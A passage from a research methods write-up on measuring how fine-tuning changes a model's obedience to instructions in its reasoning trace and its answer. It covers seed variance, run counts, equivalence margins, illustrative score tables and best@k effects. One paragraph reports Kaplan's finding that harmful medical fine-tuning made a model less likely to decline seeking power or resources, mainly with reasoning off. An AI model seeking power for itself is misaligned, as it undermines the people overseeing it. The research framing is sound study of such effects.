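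$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{v}{n}}$$

If $\tau$ is 4.4 points, one training run with the 620 reused prompts from above gives a standard error of 4.7 points. Using 100 times as many prompts lowers it only to 4.4 points, while training eight runs and keeping the 620 prompts lowers it to 2.4.

*Why2Speak* (2026) repeats two kinds of reinforcement learning with three seeds each and measures what it calls behavioral dependence. With a reward for accuracy, the three runs gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant by itself, so someone who had trained only once could have reported a significant effect in either direction.

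The 4.4 points come from Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who fine-tuned one model three times with different seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Their other measurements matter more here. The three models failed to write the requested answer line on 10%, 41% and 3% of questions, a standard deviation of about 20 points, while their traces stayed in Greek every time. So the seed alone can change obedience in the answer a great deal and leave one aspect of the trace untouched. (The trace score was at its ceiling, which partly explains its stability.)

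Results from other training vary less between seeds. In its 2026 seed analysis, *Correctness vs Efficiency* reports standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points for a 32B model trained by reinforcement learning on code, and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7B model. *PRIOR* (2026) applies the same reinforcement learning from two starting points and finds a spread of 0.19 points from one and 1.08 from the other, so the tester should estimate the spread for each branch separately. These figures are for accuracy, and obedience may vary more.

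*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a way to turn the spread into a number of runs. To detect a difference $\Delta$ between two branches, each needs about

$$m = 2\left(\frac{(z_{0.025}+z_{0.20})\,\tau}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

If the spread is 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per branch, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes about 100. The spread has to be calculated from independent runs, because differences between prompts, or between checkpoints of one run, measure other things.

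Comparing a branch with its fixed starting model takes about half as many runs. Eight runs per branch is a reasonable plan if $\tau$ is about 4.4. With 2,400 reused prompts, the standard error is 1.8 points and the smallest detectable change is about 6 points, allowing for the extra uncertainty of having only eight runs. If $\tau$ is 10, the same design can detect only changes of about 12 points or more. Three pilot runs would give only a very rough first estimate of the spread. The 95% interval for Kirouane and Petrocheilos's 4.4 points runs from 2.3 to 27.7.

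### A margin for "no effect"

A test that finds no significant fall may have been too small to detect one. To claim that training had no meaningful effect, the tester must first say how large a change would matter, then show that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies wholly within that margin. The interval is 90% because the tester checks each end separately at the 5% level.

Suppose the margin for the answer is 5 points either way, and eight runs give a measured change of −1. With a standard error of 1.8, the interval goes from −4.4 to +2.4, so the tester can rule out a change as large as 5 points. With a standard error of 4, the interval goes from −8.6 to +6.6, so the result is inconclusive.

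Testers have to set the margin before they see the data, because once they have seen the interval they can always choose a margin that contains it. Kaplan uses 5 points as a reference and acknowledges not fixing it before the measurements. Kirouane and Petrocheilos set a threshold in advance for their reward for obedience, and had to report that a gain of 9.1 points fell short of it.

The trace needs a margin smaller than 5 points, which would allow a fall from 16% to 11%, a loss of almost a third of the trace's compliance. A 5-point fall from 57% is a change of about 0.2 in log-odds, and the same change from 16% is a fall of only 2.5 points. Detecting a fall that small takes about 3,150 prompts per checkpoint if the tester doesn't reuse prompts, so calling a small trace score stable requires a large sample.

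### If both scores fall

The scores in this table and the next three are invented for illustration. Each score is an average over eight runs, except the starting model's, because there is only one starting model. We assume that changes in score have a standard error of 1.8 points for the answer and 1 point for the trace, and that the two branches solve about the same number of problems.

| Illustrative scores | Start | Mathematics branch | Combined branch |
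|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obeys | 57% | 47% | 59% |
| Trace obeys | 16% | 6% | 21% |

These results would show that training on plain mathematics lowered this model's control over both its reasoning trace and its answer. The combined branch learned as much mathematics without losing control, so the loss is not an inevitable result of better problem solving. The results would not show that control over the trace fell more than control over the answer, because the two falls are equal in percentage points but different in log-odds.

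Longer traces could explain why compliance fell in both the trace and the answer. A longer trace gives the model more chances to break a rule and puts more text between the instruction and the answer. The next step is to compare the first 300 words of the traces before and after training, using rules that apply to every sentence, such as writing in capital letters. If the openings follow the rules as often as before, length probably accounts for the fall in the trace. Giving each checkpoint the other's traces would then test whether the new traces also make the answer less compliant.

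### If only the trace score falls

| Illustrative scores | Start | Mathematics branch | Combined branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obeys | 57% | 56% | 60% |
| Trace obeys | 16% | 6% | 20% |

The 90% interval for the change in answer control, worked out above, runs from −4.4 to +2.4 points. The tester can therefore say that training reduced trace control but lowered answer control by less than 5 points, if at all, which is a stronger claim than "no significant change".

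The trained model may still be following the trace instructions, but in its answers instead of its traces. Running the checkers on the answers it wrote under those instructions would test this without new responses.

The finding about the answer also applies only with thinking switched on. Kaplan fine-tuned a 9B Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested how often it declined to seek extra power or resources for itself. Compared with a copy trained on correct advice, it declined 1.2 points less often with reasoning on, which is within the noise, and 30.4 points less often with reasoning off. The harmful training therefore had little effect on answers written after a reasoning trace. Control over format might behave quite differently, but scoring the same checkpoints with thinking off is an easy way to check.

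### If only the answer score falls

| Illustrative scores | Start | Mathematics branch | Combined branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obeys | 57% | 47% | 58% |
| Trace obeys | 16% | 16% | 22% |

Here the average score for the answer fell by 10 points, while the interval for the trace extends about 1.9 points either way and fits within its 2.5-point margin. On either scale, the score fell more for the answer than for the trace.

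But the average may not describe any of the runs. Six runs at 55% and two at 23% also average 47%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw something like this in their three runs: accuracy and obedience dropped together in one, while the others stayed close. The tester should look at the eight scores before interpreting their mean. If two runs collapsed, the tester would need more runs to estimate how often that happens.

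If all eight runs lie between 45% and 49%, the loss is a consistent result of the training. The cause could be the new traces, even though they follow instructions as often as the old ones, or a change in how the model's weights produce the answer. The most useful next test is to swap the old and new traces. If the cause is in the weights, activations at the closing marker could show whether the model still represents the instruction when it starts to answer.

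### If the average rises while best@k falls

| Illustrative scores | Start | Mathematics branch | Combined branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, pass@1 | 57% | 62% | 66% |
| Answer, best@32 | 92% | 84% | 91% |
| Trace, pass@1 | 16% | 18% | 24% |
| Trace, best@32 | 48% | 37% | 50% |

Wei and colleagues found this pattern for instructions about the response. On a single try, the mathematics branch obeys slightly more often in its answers, but over repeated tries it succeeds at least once on fewer prompts. This decrease matters mainly for later training. The 2-point rise in the trace is within the noise.

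The fall in best@32 may not be a loss of control, though, because at least one of 32 tries may pass by accident. If a text satisfies a rule by accident 2% of the time, the probability that at least one of 32 will pass is $1-0.98^{32}$, or 48%. If training makes the model's writing more uniform and the accident rate drops to 1%, best@32 falls to 28% even though the model follows the instruction no less than before. This could partly explain the trace scores in the table. The tester should also compute best@32 for the same prompts without the instruction, at both checkpoints, to see how much of the fall remains after accounting for accidental passes.

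Different seeds can produce the pattern too. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports three GRPO runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics that differed only in their seed. One run solved 7.6% of problems on an average try and 47.8% within 256 tries. Another solved 8.7% on an average try but only 44.4% within 256. Within 32 tries, the three runs were only half a point apart. The falls in best@32 that Wei and colleagues measured in the same model were several times larger, so chance is unlikely to explain them if obedience varies as little between runs as those mathematics scores did. Only repeated runs scored on instructions would show whether obedience varies that little.
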